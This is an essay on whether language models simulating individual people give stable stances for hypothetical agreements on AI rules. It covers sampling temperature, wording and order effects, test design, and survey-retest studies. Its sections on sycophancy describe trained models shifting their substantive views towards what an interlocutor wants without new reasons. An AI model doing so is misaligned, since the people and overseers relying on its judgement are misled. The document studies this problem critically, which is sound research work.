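# The instability of simulated individual standpoints under changes of prompt and social pressure

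## Simulated standpoints and the agreements they are meant to enter

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can answer questions in the character of a particular real person. It receives information about the person, such as their age, earlier survey answers or an interview transcript, and produces the answer they might give to a new question. Pollsters and market researchers already use such simulations. Some researchers want to go further and let the simulation stand in for the person when a group agrees on common rules, including rules for AI systems to follow. This use depends on the answer staying the same when only the way of asking changes.

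In a hypothetical case, an interviewer talks with a scientist for an hour about work, privacy and trust in colleagues. A model receives the transcript and a proposed rule that an AI assistant may open a colleague's protected file without permission if the colleague cannot be reached and everyone involved stands to gain. The model answers that the scientist would accept the rule. Someone then rewords it to say that if a colleague cannot be reached and everyone involved stands to gain, an AI assistant does not need permission to open the colleague's protected file. The transcript is unchanged and the rule allows the same acts, but the model now answers that the scientist would reject it. Whoever is drafting the agreement has no obvious reason to prefer one answer over the other.

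A *proxy* is a model set up to answer as one particular person would, and the *dossier* is the information it receives about that person. A *stance* is the proxy's answer to one question, such as whether to accept a rule. The person's *standpoint* is broader and includes the reasons and priorities from which stances follow. A *frame* is any feature of how someone asks a question that should not affect the answer. In the scientist's case, the stance changed when the frame did.

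### How a proxy produces an answer

The dossiers used in practice vary. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, includes a prompt that supplies one participant's interview transcript and a policy recommendation. The model must return a predicted agreement from 0 to 100, a confidence score and a short explanation drawn from the participant's experiences. In the market-research study *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), the prompt casts the model as the "Digital Twin of a specific human". Some twins received only demographic facts, while others received a full profile with interview answers and personality scales. One template in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) lists a person's past survey answers, including strong agreement that neighbours should keep their distance during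 the COVID-19 pandemic, and then adds a new question about the pandemic.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. For a proxy, the text so far is the dossier followed by the question. The software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the distribution depends on all the preceding text, any rewording can shift it.

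This procedure doesn't require the model to settle on a view before it answers. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot pretends to have thought of an object, answers yes-or-no questions, and then names the object. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A dossier similarly rules out many characters but usually leaves more than one.

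How much the draw matters depends on a setting called *temperature*. If the model gives option *a* the probability p(a), then at temperature T the software draws *a* with a probability proportional to p(a)^(1/T). Suppose a proxy puts 60% on "accept" and 40% on "reject". At T = 1 it draws with those probabilities, so two independent draws disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At T = 2 the split flattens to about 55–45. At T = 0.15 it sharpens to about 94–6, and two draws disagree 12% of the time. As T approaches zero, the probability that the proxy accepts approaches 100%.

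Low temperature therefore makes a proxy's answers repeatable, which is easy to mistake for a stable position. At temperature zero, a proxy split 51–49 between two answers is as consistent as one split 99–1, although a trivial rewording could change the first proxy's answer. Studies also differ in the temperatures they use. *AI-Moderated Interviews* used temperature zero throughout. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated respondents to the European Social Survey, ran one commercial model at a fixed default of 1 and another at zero, and repeated generations only for the first.

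Researchers can avoid the randomness of sampled answers by reading the answer probabilities directly, if the model's interface exposes them. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, did so for two openly available models but had to use a single sampled answer for a closed one. Simulated populations tend to be too uniform, and a common remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes sampling more random, or to add invented life stories. On one of their models, they found that these remedies left simulated people far less consistent than real ones. The simulated people's *retest reliability*, meaning how closely answers to the same questions agree across two occasions, was between 33% and 59% of that of human respondents retested over ten days.

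### Training for agreeableness

Most models that people use as proxies have had a second round of training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Shanahan and colleagues note that companies want the assistant to be friendly, helpful and polite, which they achieve partly through prompts and partly through further training. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

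According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed a set of raters' comparisons of responses and found that people were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how such comparisons produce a biased reward, and how optimising against that reward strengthens agreement with the user. An extreme case became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

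The resulting behaviour is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to move towards what its interlocutor says or seems to want without a good reason. A popular older definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, contrasts agreeing with the user and telling the truth. That contrast works for factual questions, such as the capital of France, but less well for a proxy, whose task is to give one person's view on a question where people legitimately differ. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a definition that applies more widely. Under this definition, a model is sycophantic when affirming the user has displaced independent judgement, even if it makes no factual error. Courtesy, genuine agreement and changes of mind in response to new evidence do not count.

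*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) also distinguishes social sycophancy, which can leave the model's judgement unchanged, from substantive sycophancy, in which the judgement changes. Substantive sycophancy is the danger for an agreement. If the questioner in the opening case replies that surely nobody who cares about privacy would accept such a rule, citing nothing from the transcript, and the proxy switches to "reject", the scientist's recorded position partly reflects the questioner's influence. Giving the model a character to play does not undo its training, so a proxy may show an assistant's readiness to please even when the person it represents has none.

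### Hypothetical agreement

Agreement is an appealing basis for AI rules because people disagree about values and no one party should impose its own. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argued in Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI?* (2023) that everyone the technology affects should have a say in its principles. They also noted that this is difficult in practice, because someone would have to gather views from across the globe and do it again as those views change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects adding up everybody's preferences. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on.

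Asking everyone is rarely feasible, so many theories rely on what people *would* agree to. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) distinguishes explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. Explicit consent is stated, tacit consent is inferred from conduct, and hypothetical consent is what people would give under specified conditions, such as having full information and bargaining on fair terms. Hypothetical consent supports a rule through the claim that each person has reason to accept it, but does not bind anyone as a signature does. That claim depends on an accurate account of each person's reasons.

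*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) works out one such proposal in detail. Contractualism, as the paper uses the term, holds that the right arrangement is the one the parties would freely agree to because each expects to do better under it than under their best outside option. Ideally the parties would have perfect information and unlimited time. Since they never do, the paper recommends approximations that trade accuracy against effort. The approximation that takes the most effort is for the people concerned to meet and bargain. Less effort is needed if an AI system simulates the bargain ("virtual bargaining"), in the fullest version with a model of each party's own interests and values. Applying a stored rule takes the least effort.

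On their account, one way to score an arrangement x is the Nash product, ∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(x), where Δuᵢ(x) is party i's gain compared with no cooperation. The system should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses. A resource-intensive simulation is worth running when it reduces uncertainty about the gains enough to outweigh that penalty. This condition is harder to meet if the simulated gains change with the prompt's wording, because further simulation may then produce more answers without improving our knowledge of the person.

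Levine and colleagues tested the trade-off by prompting four models in four ways on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. The protected file in the opening example comes from one of these cases. In the easy half, following the usual rule gave the right result. In the hard half, breaking the rule benefited everyone. Prompts to follow rules used little text and did badly on the hard cases. Prompts to simulate a bargain used the most text and were nearly perfect on both halves. A prompt to choose the method first fell in between. The experiment supports the claim about effort and accuracy, at least for cases built this way. It gives little evidence about proxies for real people, since the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and the parties were characters in short stories.

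What a proxy has to supply depends on the theory:

| What the theory asks of a party | What the proxy must supply | What happens if its answer shifts |
|---|---|---|
| A vote | A stance for or against | The result changes only if the vote is close |
| A bargaining position | The size of the gain or loss, compared with the outside option | The ranking of proposals can change with no change of side |
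| A power to reject | An objection and the grounds for it | One party's shift can block or release a principle |

The middle row is the least obvious. Suppose rule A brings three parties gains of 4, 3 and 1, and rule B brings each of them 2. The Nash products are 12 and 8, so A wins. If a rewording leads the third party's proxy to rate its gain from A at 0.5, the product for A drops to 6 and B wins, although all three parties still prefer A to no deal. In the best-known version of the power to reject, T. M. Scanlon's, the test is whether anyone could *reasonably* reject a principle, so a bare "reject" from a proxy would not be enough.

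*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman, 2024) sets out the wider psychological theory behind the proposal. Commenting on this theory in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. To take part in that deliberation, the proxy has to reproduce how its person would weigh other people's claims, as well as press that person's interests. Dossiers probably contain less about how the person weighs such claims than about what the person likes.

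### Stability, accuracy and authority

Any proxy that is to enter an agreement for a person raises three separate questions: whether its stance survives changes of framing (stability), whether that stance matches the person's (accuracy), and whether it may speak for the person at all (authority). The subject here is stability and how it bears on the other two.

A proxy can be stable but wrong. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026), models inferred Reddit users' stances on three families of AI models from conversations in which the user's last message was missing. About 78% of the time, the inferred stance matched the one a model assigned after reading that message. Paraphrasing the other speaker's last message changed the average stance by only −4%, compared with +44.8% when the rewrite added supporting arguments. The simulation therefore looked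 fairly stable under paraphrase, though it misjudged more than one case in five. The average may also overstate its stability, since shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A proxy that gave every person the population's average answer would never change, but it would reveal nothing about the individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) takes up this possibility.

Instability limits a proxy's accuracy. Let f be the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which a proxy changes sides between two ways of asking a yes-or-no question. Suppose the person it simulates would give the same answer both ways. Whenever the proxy flips, exactly one of its two answers is wrong. Its accuracy, averaged over the two versions, therefore cannot exceed 1 − f/2, so a flip rate of 30% caps it at 85%. Real people sometimes flip too, which loosens the bound.

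*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) divides accuracy into holding the same opinion as a person and updating it as that person would on hearing new information. It argues that a model can excel at the first and fail badly at the second. A proxy meant to deliberate needs both, because one that never changed its opinion would pass every test of stability but misrepresent anyone open to argument.

A simulation needs a person's authorisation to make agreements on their behalf, however accurately it predicts their views. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses software agents that act inside people's online accounts, requires both technical certification and continuing authorisation from the account holder that is explicit, limited to a task and revocable. The same reasoning seems to apply with more force to moral and political commitments. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), workshop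 participants trained an AI agent to act as their proxy in planning future medical care, where few people would think a good prediction enough to justify a decision. The scope of the authorisation also matters. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who act as their constituents would, from trustees, who follow their own judgement, and *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies this distinction to AI representatives.

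Builders of such representatives have begun to address these points. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines success as reaching the outcome the person would have reached, and *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) lets users correct what an agent wrote in their name. Instability undermines a proxy's authority, and neither consent nor good intentions repair that. If a proxy's stance depends on how a question is phrased, the person who authorised it has handed part of the decision to whoever writes the questions.

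### Where the variation comes from

Four things can change a proxy's stance while the person and the proposal stay the same.

*Sampling* is the random draw described above. It can change the answer even when the prompt is identical to the last letter.

*Wording* covers rephrasings of the question and of the dossier. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews tests in which paraphrases of political statements flipped a model's yes-or-no answer. Those tests measured the model's own stance, and a proxy given a detailed dossier might answer more stably.

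*Order* covers the answer options, the preceding questions, and the facts within the dossier. Research reviewed in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that language models' survey answers depend strongly on how the options are ordered and labelled, and that correcting for this pushes the answers towards an even spread. Some of what looked like opinion was apparently a tendency to pick certain positions or labels. The order of facts gets less attention. *Answering the persona, not the person* placed the respondent's values immediately before the question and tested no other arrangement.

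*Pressure* is disagreement from the other party in a conversation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists "stance instability under pressure" as a form of sycophancy and applies the term only to reversals that follow pushback with no new information, argument or context. Pressure differs from the other three sources of instability because a conversation can also contain good reasons, and a faithful proxy should respond to those as the person it represents would.

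The four overlap in practice. A reworded question usually comes with a new random draw, so the answer might have changed even without the rewording. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) dealt with this by running its questionnaire three times in the same order before shuffling the questions, to measure how much the answers varied when the questionnaire stayed the same.

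## Setting up a test of whether a simulated stance is stable

To test stability, a researcher keeps the person and the proposal fixed, changes the frame, and sees whether the proxy's answer changes. Before the first run, the researcher decides what counts as the answer and which changes of frame should make no difference.

### One answer, a distribution or a pattern

The simplest test uses a single answer. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) collected one answer for each simulated respondent and question, at a temperature of 0.3. This suits a user who will ask only once, but it can't show how much the answer would vary across runs or paraphrases, so the paper presents its results as point estimates.

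A researcher can run the same prompt many times and record the share of runs in which the proxy accepts. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compared simulated security experts with real ones, recommends treating each simulation as a random sample from a distribution specific to the model. We then learn little from a single "accept", since it could come from a proxy that accepts 90% of the time or one that accepts half the time.

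The pattern of answers across related questions comes closest to what a standpoint is. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites evidence that a model may agree both that it is an extrovert and that it is an introvert. It could give both answers every time it is asked. Similarly, a proxy might accept a rule that an AI assistant may open a colleague's protected file and also a rule that it never may. Both stances would be stable, but they would not form a usable standpoint because they contradict each other.

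Making single answers steadier can distort the correlations between them. Bang and colleagues gave the open model Qwen only demographic profiles and then sharpened its answer probabilities, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Retest reliability rose from 52% to 94% of the human level, but the error in the correlations between questions rose from 1.65 to 2.54. Two samples of real people differ by 1.10 on this measure. The simulated members of each party had converged on one typical set of answers.

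The distribution is probably enough for a vote on one rule, but an agreement that covers several rules, or trades one against another, also needs the pattern.

### Flip rate and retest reliability

Suppose a proxy accepts with probability p under one prompt and q under another. If each prompt is run once, the two answers will differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is the expected flip rate for that question. On a rating scale, the researcher also needs a cutoff between accepting and rejecting. Bang and colleagues use the midpoint, so on a seven-point scale a move from 5 to 3 is a flip but a move from 7 to 5 is not, though both cover two points.

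A proxy that accepts almost everything will have a low flip rate, however good or bad its answers are. If it accepts 95% of proposals at random, two runs disagree only 9.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It equals (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the chance agreement. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the proxy that accepts at random gets 0.

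Retest reliability compares the differences between people with the noise within each of them. For question j, Bang and colleagues compute

Var_r(E[x_rj]) / (Var_r(E[x_rj]) + E_r[Var(x_rj)])

where x_rj is the answer of simulated person r. The numerator measures how far people's average answers lie from one another. The term added in the denominator is the average random variation in one person's answers. If that random variation is 0.5 and the people's averages have a variance of 2, reliability is 0.8. In a more uniform group, whose averages have a variance of 0.5, it drops to 0.5, although no proxy has become less steady. Retest reliability therefore describes a group, and the flip rate is more useful to someone judging a single proxy. High reliability also leaves open whether the differences between proxies match those between the real people, which requires separating the item mean (the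 average answer people give) from each person's own signal.

The formula assumes that the test and retest use the same prompt. When Bang and colleagues reworded the questions for the retest, every type of simulated person became less reliable.

### A control for every changed prompt

Each run of a prompt samples a new answer at random, so some answers would flip after a rewording even if the new words had no effect. The researcher therefore has to run the original prompt again and compare the number of flips between identical prompts with the number after rewording.

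Repeating the changed prompt as well is better still. If a proxy accepts with probability p under the original prompt and q under the changed one, two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the changed prompt with probability 2q(1 − q). The flip rate between the prompts exceeds the average of these two rates by (p − q)². Suppose a proxy always accepts under the original wording and accepts half the time under the new one. Repeating the original never produces a flip, so a researcher who repeated only that prompt would attribute the whole 50% flip rate to a change of position. With both controls, the excess is 25 percentage points, and the other 25 come from randomness in the answers to the new wording.

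Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show that sampling noise is easily mistaken for an effect of wording. They tested models that pick the better of two answers. In one control, they gave identical prompts different hidden labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per prompt, the usual calculation still gave an effect of 0.041 for Qwen. A correction based on agreement between separate calls brought this to −0.005. In another comparison, Qwen appeared more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3, but the same correction showed that it was less sensitive.

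Testing whether a stance is stable requires changing the prompt, because repeating the same prompt doesn't show how much the answers depend on it. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets as offensive or hateful under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. Median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs, though the two figures use slightly different versions of kappa.

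The number of runs also limits which sources of variation a test can separate. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) crossed 1,000 complaints with 36 personas, two sets of rewrites and six option orders, but ran each combination only once. Its analysis therefore could not separate the effect of option order from random noise, which together accounted for 12.4% of the variation within complaints.

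Some apparent flips come from the software that scores the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and traced much of their apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. A proxy that replies "I could live with that" has accepted, but a program searching for "accept" may not count it. Pressure tests also need a matched control, such as an extra turn of conversation without disagreement.

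### Eighty runs of one question

Suppose a researcher asks the scientist's proxy whether it accepts the rule about protected files. The researcher uses four wordings, puts the answer options in two orders, and runs each of the eight combinations ten times. The acceptance rates are invented:

| Wording | "Accept" listed first | "Reject" listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
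| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

Overall the proxy accepts in 60 of 80 runs, or 75%. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the variance of the answers is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Treating the rates as exact, it divides as follows:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Average of p(1 − p) over the eight combinations | 0.1125 | 60% |
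| Wording | Average squared distance of the four wording averages from 0.75 | 0.0688 | 36.7% |
| Order | Average squared distance of the two order averages (0.825 and 0.675) from 0.75 | 0.0056 | 3% |
| Interaction | What remains | 0.0006 | 0.3% |

The interaction is the extent to which the effect of order differs from one wording to another, and here it is negligible.

The scientist's proxy accepts the rule in 54 of the 60 runs under A, B and D but rejects it in 14 of the 20 under C, so whoever chooses the wording can largely choose the answer. A reader who sees only "75% acceptance" would probably conclude that the proxy leans towards the rule, with some noise. A different proxy that accepted 75% of the time under every wording and order would have the same acceptance rate and the same total variance, but all of that variance would come from sampling.

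Comparing flip rates with controls shows the same thing for each pair. Between B and D, with the order held fixed, the flip rate is 21%, close to the 20.5% for identical prompts, so it is little evidence of sensitivity to wording. Between A and C, the flip rate is 67%, compared with 24.5% for the controls.

Lowering the temperature would not help. If the acceptance rates reflect the model's probabilities for a one-word answer, then at temperature zero the proxy always accepts under A, B and D and always rejects under C. Acceptance is still 75% and the variance is still 0.1875, but all of the variance now comes from wording. Feng and colleagues measured a similar shift in Qwen. As they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to under 1%, while the corrected effect of wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected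 figure did not show this increase because it was about 0.055 at both temperatures.

In a real test the rates would be estimates, and sampling noise would inflate the wording component. With K wordings, two orders and R runs of each combination, the average inflation under Feng and colleagues' formula is (K − 1)/(2KR) times the sampling component. For the proxy above, where the true wording component is 0.069, the estimate would average about 0.073 with ten runs per combination and about 0.090 with two.

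After a few repeats of each wording, adding new wordings is more useful than adding more repeats. Four wordings are only a few of the many someone might use, so *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its tested prompts as a sample from a larger set. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) asked simulated shoppers about sneakers and boots. With ten shoppers and one 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, running 20 wordings five times each detected the difference between the products in 85% of trials, compared with 52% for five wordings run 20 times each.

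Their control experiment split 50 paraphrases of the sneaker message into two halves and compared them, so any "preference" had to be false. With 50 simulated shoppers, a standard statistical test found a preference in more than half the trials for most models, instead of the intended 5%. The test assumes that each shopper is independent evidence, but a given wording tended to push many of them in the same direction. Errors from wording may therefore not cancel out when a drafter tests one text of a multi-party agreement on a panel of proxies.

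### Checks that the answers fit together

Stable answers can still be incoherent, and a researcher can look for incoherence without an expensive survey. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose two checks for teams deciding whether to simulate opinions. Their proxies stood for groups, with models answering as a man, a woman or an average person to rate, on a six-point scale, how harmful various claims were to certain groups.

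Their check of logical consistency compares the ratings of simulated men, simulated women and a simulated average person. If men average 2 and women 4, the average person cannot be at 5. The weak version requires the average person's rating to fall between those of men and women on a set share of the claims in a topic. The strong version requires a single mix of men and women, such as half and half, to account for the average person's ratings across the whole topic. The reported results cover six models, four divisive topics and four ways of prompting for the average, for 96 combinations in total. Twelve passed the weak version when the required share was 80% of claims, and two passed when it was 90%. Nineteen passed the strong version.

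The other check compares the simulated gap between men and women with what informed people would expect. Claims such as "A circle is round" should produce no gap, and claims about abortion should produce one. The researchers tested three releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3, Mistral Large and Amazon's Titan. Seven of these nine models showed a gender gap on the uncontroversial claims. GPT-4 and Mistral did not, but they also showed no significant gap on abortion, so no model met both expectations. Compared with a small human survey, the GPT-3.5 releases tended to exaggerate gaps on less divisive topics, and the other models tended to shrink them on divisive ones. Fine-tuning one GPT-3.5 release on human ratings brought it into line with expectations on every topic tested, but its score on the weak consistency check fell to 19%, from 44% with prompting alone. All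 nine models are now old, so the checks are of more lasting interest than the scores.

In the preprint of the same title, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) tested seven models and proposed three checks. The published version adds the weak version of logical consistency and includes GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, but it drops the check for stability across model updates, which gives the same prompt to successive releases of one model. That check matters for agreements, which may well outlast the model release that produced a party's stance. Between the June and November 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, simulated men's ratings of abortion claims moved by 1.25 points, while simulated women's barely moved.

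Neither version tests whether one individual's simulated stance stays the same when the prompt is reworded. For a single proxy, an equivalent of the "circle is round" claims would be a question that the dossier settles outright. If the scientist said in the interview that nobody should ever open their files, the proxy should report that under every frame, and a proxy that doesn't is hardly worth testing on harder questions.

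### Whether two wordings mean the same

How to interpret the 80 runs depends on whether wording C states the same rule as the others. If it does, wording accounts for 37% of the variance. If C permits something the others don't, a faithful proxy may be right to reject it, and the researcher should leave it out. Without C, acceptance rises to 90% and wording's share of the variance falls to 2%.

Published tests contain many such doubtful cases. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) illustrates its method with a question on whether higher education should be free. One paraphrase asks whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". A person could consistently call free university fair and still oppose making governments pay for it, and the financial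 burden of studying includes rent as well as tuition. One author checked all the paraphrases, so the paper has no measure of how much a second reader would have agreed. One of Helm and Priebe's 50 equivalent messages about sneakers mentions running shoes. They note that the surveyor has to decide what counts as equivalent.

A test is weaker when people can dispute whether its paraphrases mean the same thing, because a flip in the proxy's stance could then come from instability or from a real difference in meaning. Restricting the test to trivial edits avoids this dispute but may make the proxy look more stable than it would be in use, where people rephrase freely.

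One option is to make one kind of edit at a time. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) instructed two models to change only the prepositions, synonyms, grammatical voice, formality or dialect of a text. Human annotators accepted a paraphrase only if it made the requested edit, kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted between 64% and 92% of paraphrases, depending on the model and the kind of edit. Even swapping synonyms sometimes changed the meaning, and annotators rejected roughly 7% of one model's synonym paraphrases and 13% of the other's for this reason. A researcher who uses model-written paraphrases without checking them will count some of these changes in meaning as instability.

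Researchers can also test whether two wordings are equivalent by comparing people's answers to them. Research reviewed in *Probable but Not Valid* found that language models react to wording changes that do not affect human answers. If a group of people answers both wordings alike and the proxy does not, a difference in meaning is less likely to explain the proxy's shift, though individual people's shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the group's average.

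Two wordings of a proposed rule are equivalent if they permit, require and forbid the same acts. To check this, several readers who have not seen the proxy's answers can apply each wording to a list of cases and mark any case where the verdicts differ. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends using at least three meaning-preserving variants and publishing the exact prompts, which lets others challenge a paraphrase later. If readers disagree about whether a pair is equivalent, the researcher can report the flip rate with and without that pair.

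## Asking the same question again

A proxy's answer can change even when the dossier and the question stay the same, because the software draws each answer at random. Repeating the question is the least demanding test of stability, yet some proxies change sides about twice as often as real people do, while others hardly ever change.

### A survey answered twice

Bang and colleagues compared simulated people with real ones who had answered the same survey twice. In their main survey, 622 Americans recruited online answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes on a seven-point scale. Most answered again ten days later. The researchers chose their settings using half of this survey and tested them on the other half. They then tried the same settings on 12 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey and on five questions about federal spending.

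The basic dossier gave a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Three models answered from it, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1-Sol. For the two open-weight models, the researchers read the probability of each answer option and calculated retest reliability as before, by dividing the variance between simulated people by the total variance. They then divided the result by the correlation between real respondents' first and second answers. A score of 100% means that the simulated people are as consistent as the real ones.

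On Qwen, the usual methods for making simulated people more varied, including an instruction to hold mixed views, reached only the 33% to 59% given earlier. Simulated people gave two answers on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real respondents. Some real respondents had presumably changed their minds in those ten days, but every switch in the simulation was noise.

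Part of this noise came from *calibration*, a correction that adjusts simulated answers to match published survey totals. Suppose a model has every Democrat support a tax that only 70% of real Democrats support. Calibration has to change 30% of those answers to opposition, but there is no information about which Democrats are opposed, so each one ends up with a 30% chance of opposing the tax. Simulated people with only the basic dossier scored 62% on Qwen when the researchers matched overall totals and 52% when they matched totals within each party. Calibration is useful for a pollster who needs accurate totals, but it would make little sense for a proxy that speaks for one person.

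Gemma was much steadier. All but one of the methods switched sides less often than people did. GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers simply asked twice, was at least as consistent as people with every type of dossier. The table compares the three models when they had only the basic dossier:

| Model | Retest reliability (people = 100%) | Spread of answers within a party (people = 1) | Share of variance explained by party (people = 1) |
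|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 52% | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| Gemma | 98% | 0.56 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 138% | 0.41 | 7.6 |

The reliability figures for Qwen and Gemma were measured after calibration within parties, and all other figures before any calibration. All three models had the same six facts about each respondent, so extra information about the person cannot explain the steadiness of Gemma and GPT-6.1-Sol. Gemma puts more of its probability on a single answer. The steadiest model's simulated people also differed least from others in their party.

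### Sharpening the answers

If a proxy is unsteady because its probabilities are spread over several answers, one remedy is to concentrate them. Bang and colleagues do this by *sharpening*, which applies the temperature formula to the stored probabilities with the temperature, τ, set below 1.

For example, four simulated people might support a tax with probabilities of 70%, 60%, 40% and 30%. The first two are Democrats and the others are Republicans. The variance between them is 0.025 and the average random variance within each person is 0.225, so their reliability is 0.025/0.25, or 0.1. With τ = 0.05, the setting the researchers used for ordinary simulated people, 60% becomes 99.97% and 40% becomes 0.03%. Reliability rises almost to 1. But the Democrats now nearly always support the tax and the Republicans nearly always oppose it, so the difference between the two Democrats has almost disappeared.

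The same thing happened in the study with more than just the basic dossier. Sharpening brought four types of simulated person on Qwen to between 93% and 99% of human reliability, but their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate and veterans' care, became 1.6 to 1.9 times as correlated as among real people. A Democrat who disagrees with the party on one of these issues would get a proxy that misrepresents them more consistently than before sharpening.

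### Invented deviations

Bang and colleagues instead make simulated people differ from one another in lasting ways before sharpening their answers. They assign each person a random level of political engagement, a random importance for each of six broad values, and a position on each issue relative to the person's own party. Less engaged people depart from the party line more often, as political scientists have found among real voters. One example is a college-educated man in his thirties, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics. On taxes, his dossier puts him noticeably to the right of people who share his general politics, and on banking it puts him noticeably to their left.

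On Qwen, these simulated people reached 95% of human reliability and switched sides in 7.4% of cases. Their opinions on unrelated issues were about as correlated as real people's. Both parts of the method were necessary. Without sharpening, reliability fell to 54%. Replacing the political details with hobbies and daily routines raised the error in the correlations between questions from 1.68 to 2.10. Rewording the questions for the second round lowered reliability from 95% to 83%, still far above the 32% to 44% of the other methods at their chosen settings. (The study also tested news-style framing, and all its simulated people overreacted to it.) On Gemma, the method made answers too stable, and only 0.4% of them changed sides.

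This improves simulations of a population, but it doesn't help to represent an individual, because the random draw doesn't depend on the respondent's own answers. With a different draw, the same Democrat could be to the left of his party on taxes, and the simulated population would be about as realistic. Across six sets of draws, the correlation error on Qwen stayed between 1.60 and 1.76. Since the draws are symmetrical, even when the real respondent departs from the party line, the invented departure will be in the wrong direction half the time. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that they match distributions and correlations, not individual respondents.

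The obvious next step for a proxy would be to replace the invented deviations with recorded ones from an interview or earlier answers. The study did not test this, but one of its checks suggests that the benefit may be limited to the issues the record covers. When the dossiers stated deviations on only three of the five issues, the other two remained as closely tied to the rest as if the dossiers had stated none. A scientist's recorded views on privacy, for example, may therefore do little to make the proxy's answers about sharing credit for a discovery more individual.

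### Audits in which proxies were steadier

Other studies have found much higher reliability. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models against a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees on their attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. Each employee's dossier had facts such as age, role, sector and length of service, plus two ratings of recent changes in their organisation. To measure retest reliability, the researchers had 31 of the models complete the questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 dossiers. They then calculated an intraclass correlation, which, like Bang and colleagues' formula, is the share of variance that lies between people.

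Scores ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three others, with a median of 0.87. Of the 31 models, 23 scored at least 0.78, a figure from published retests of people. Smaller versions of a model could be much less steady. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67 and GPT-5.4-nano 0.56. But larger models were not always steadier. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 0.92, while a Qwen model more than ten times as large scored only 0.60.

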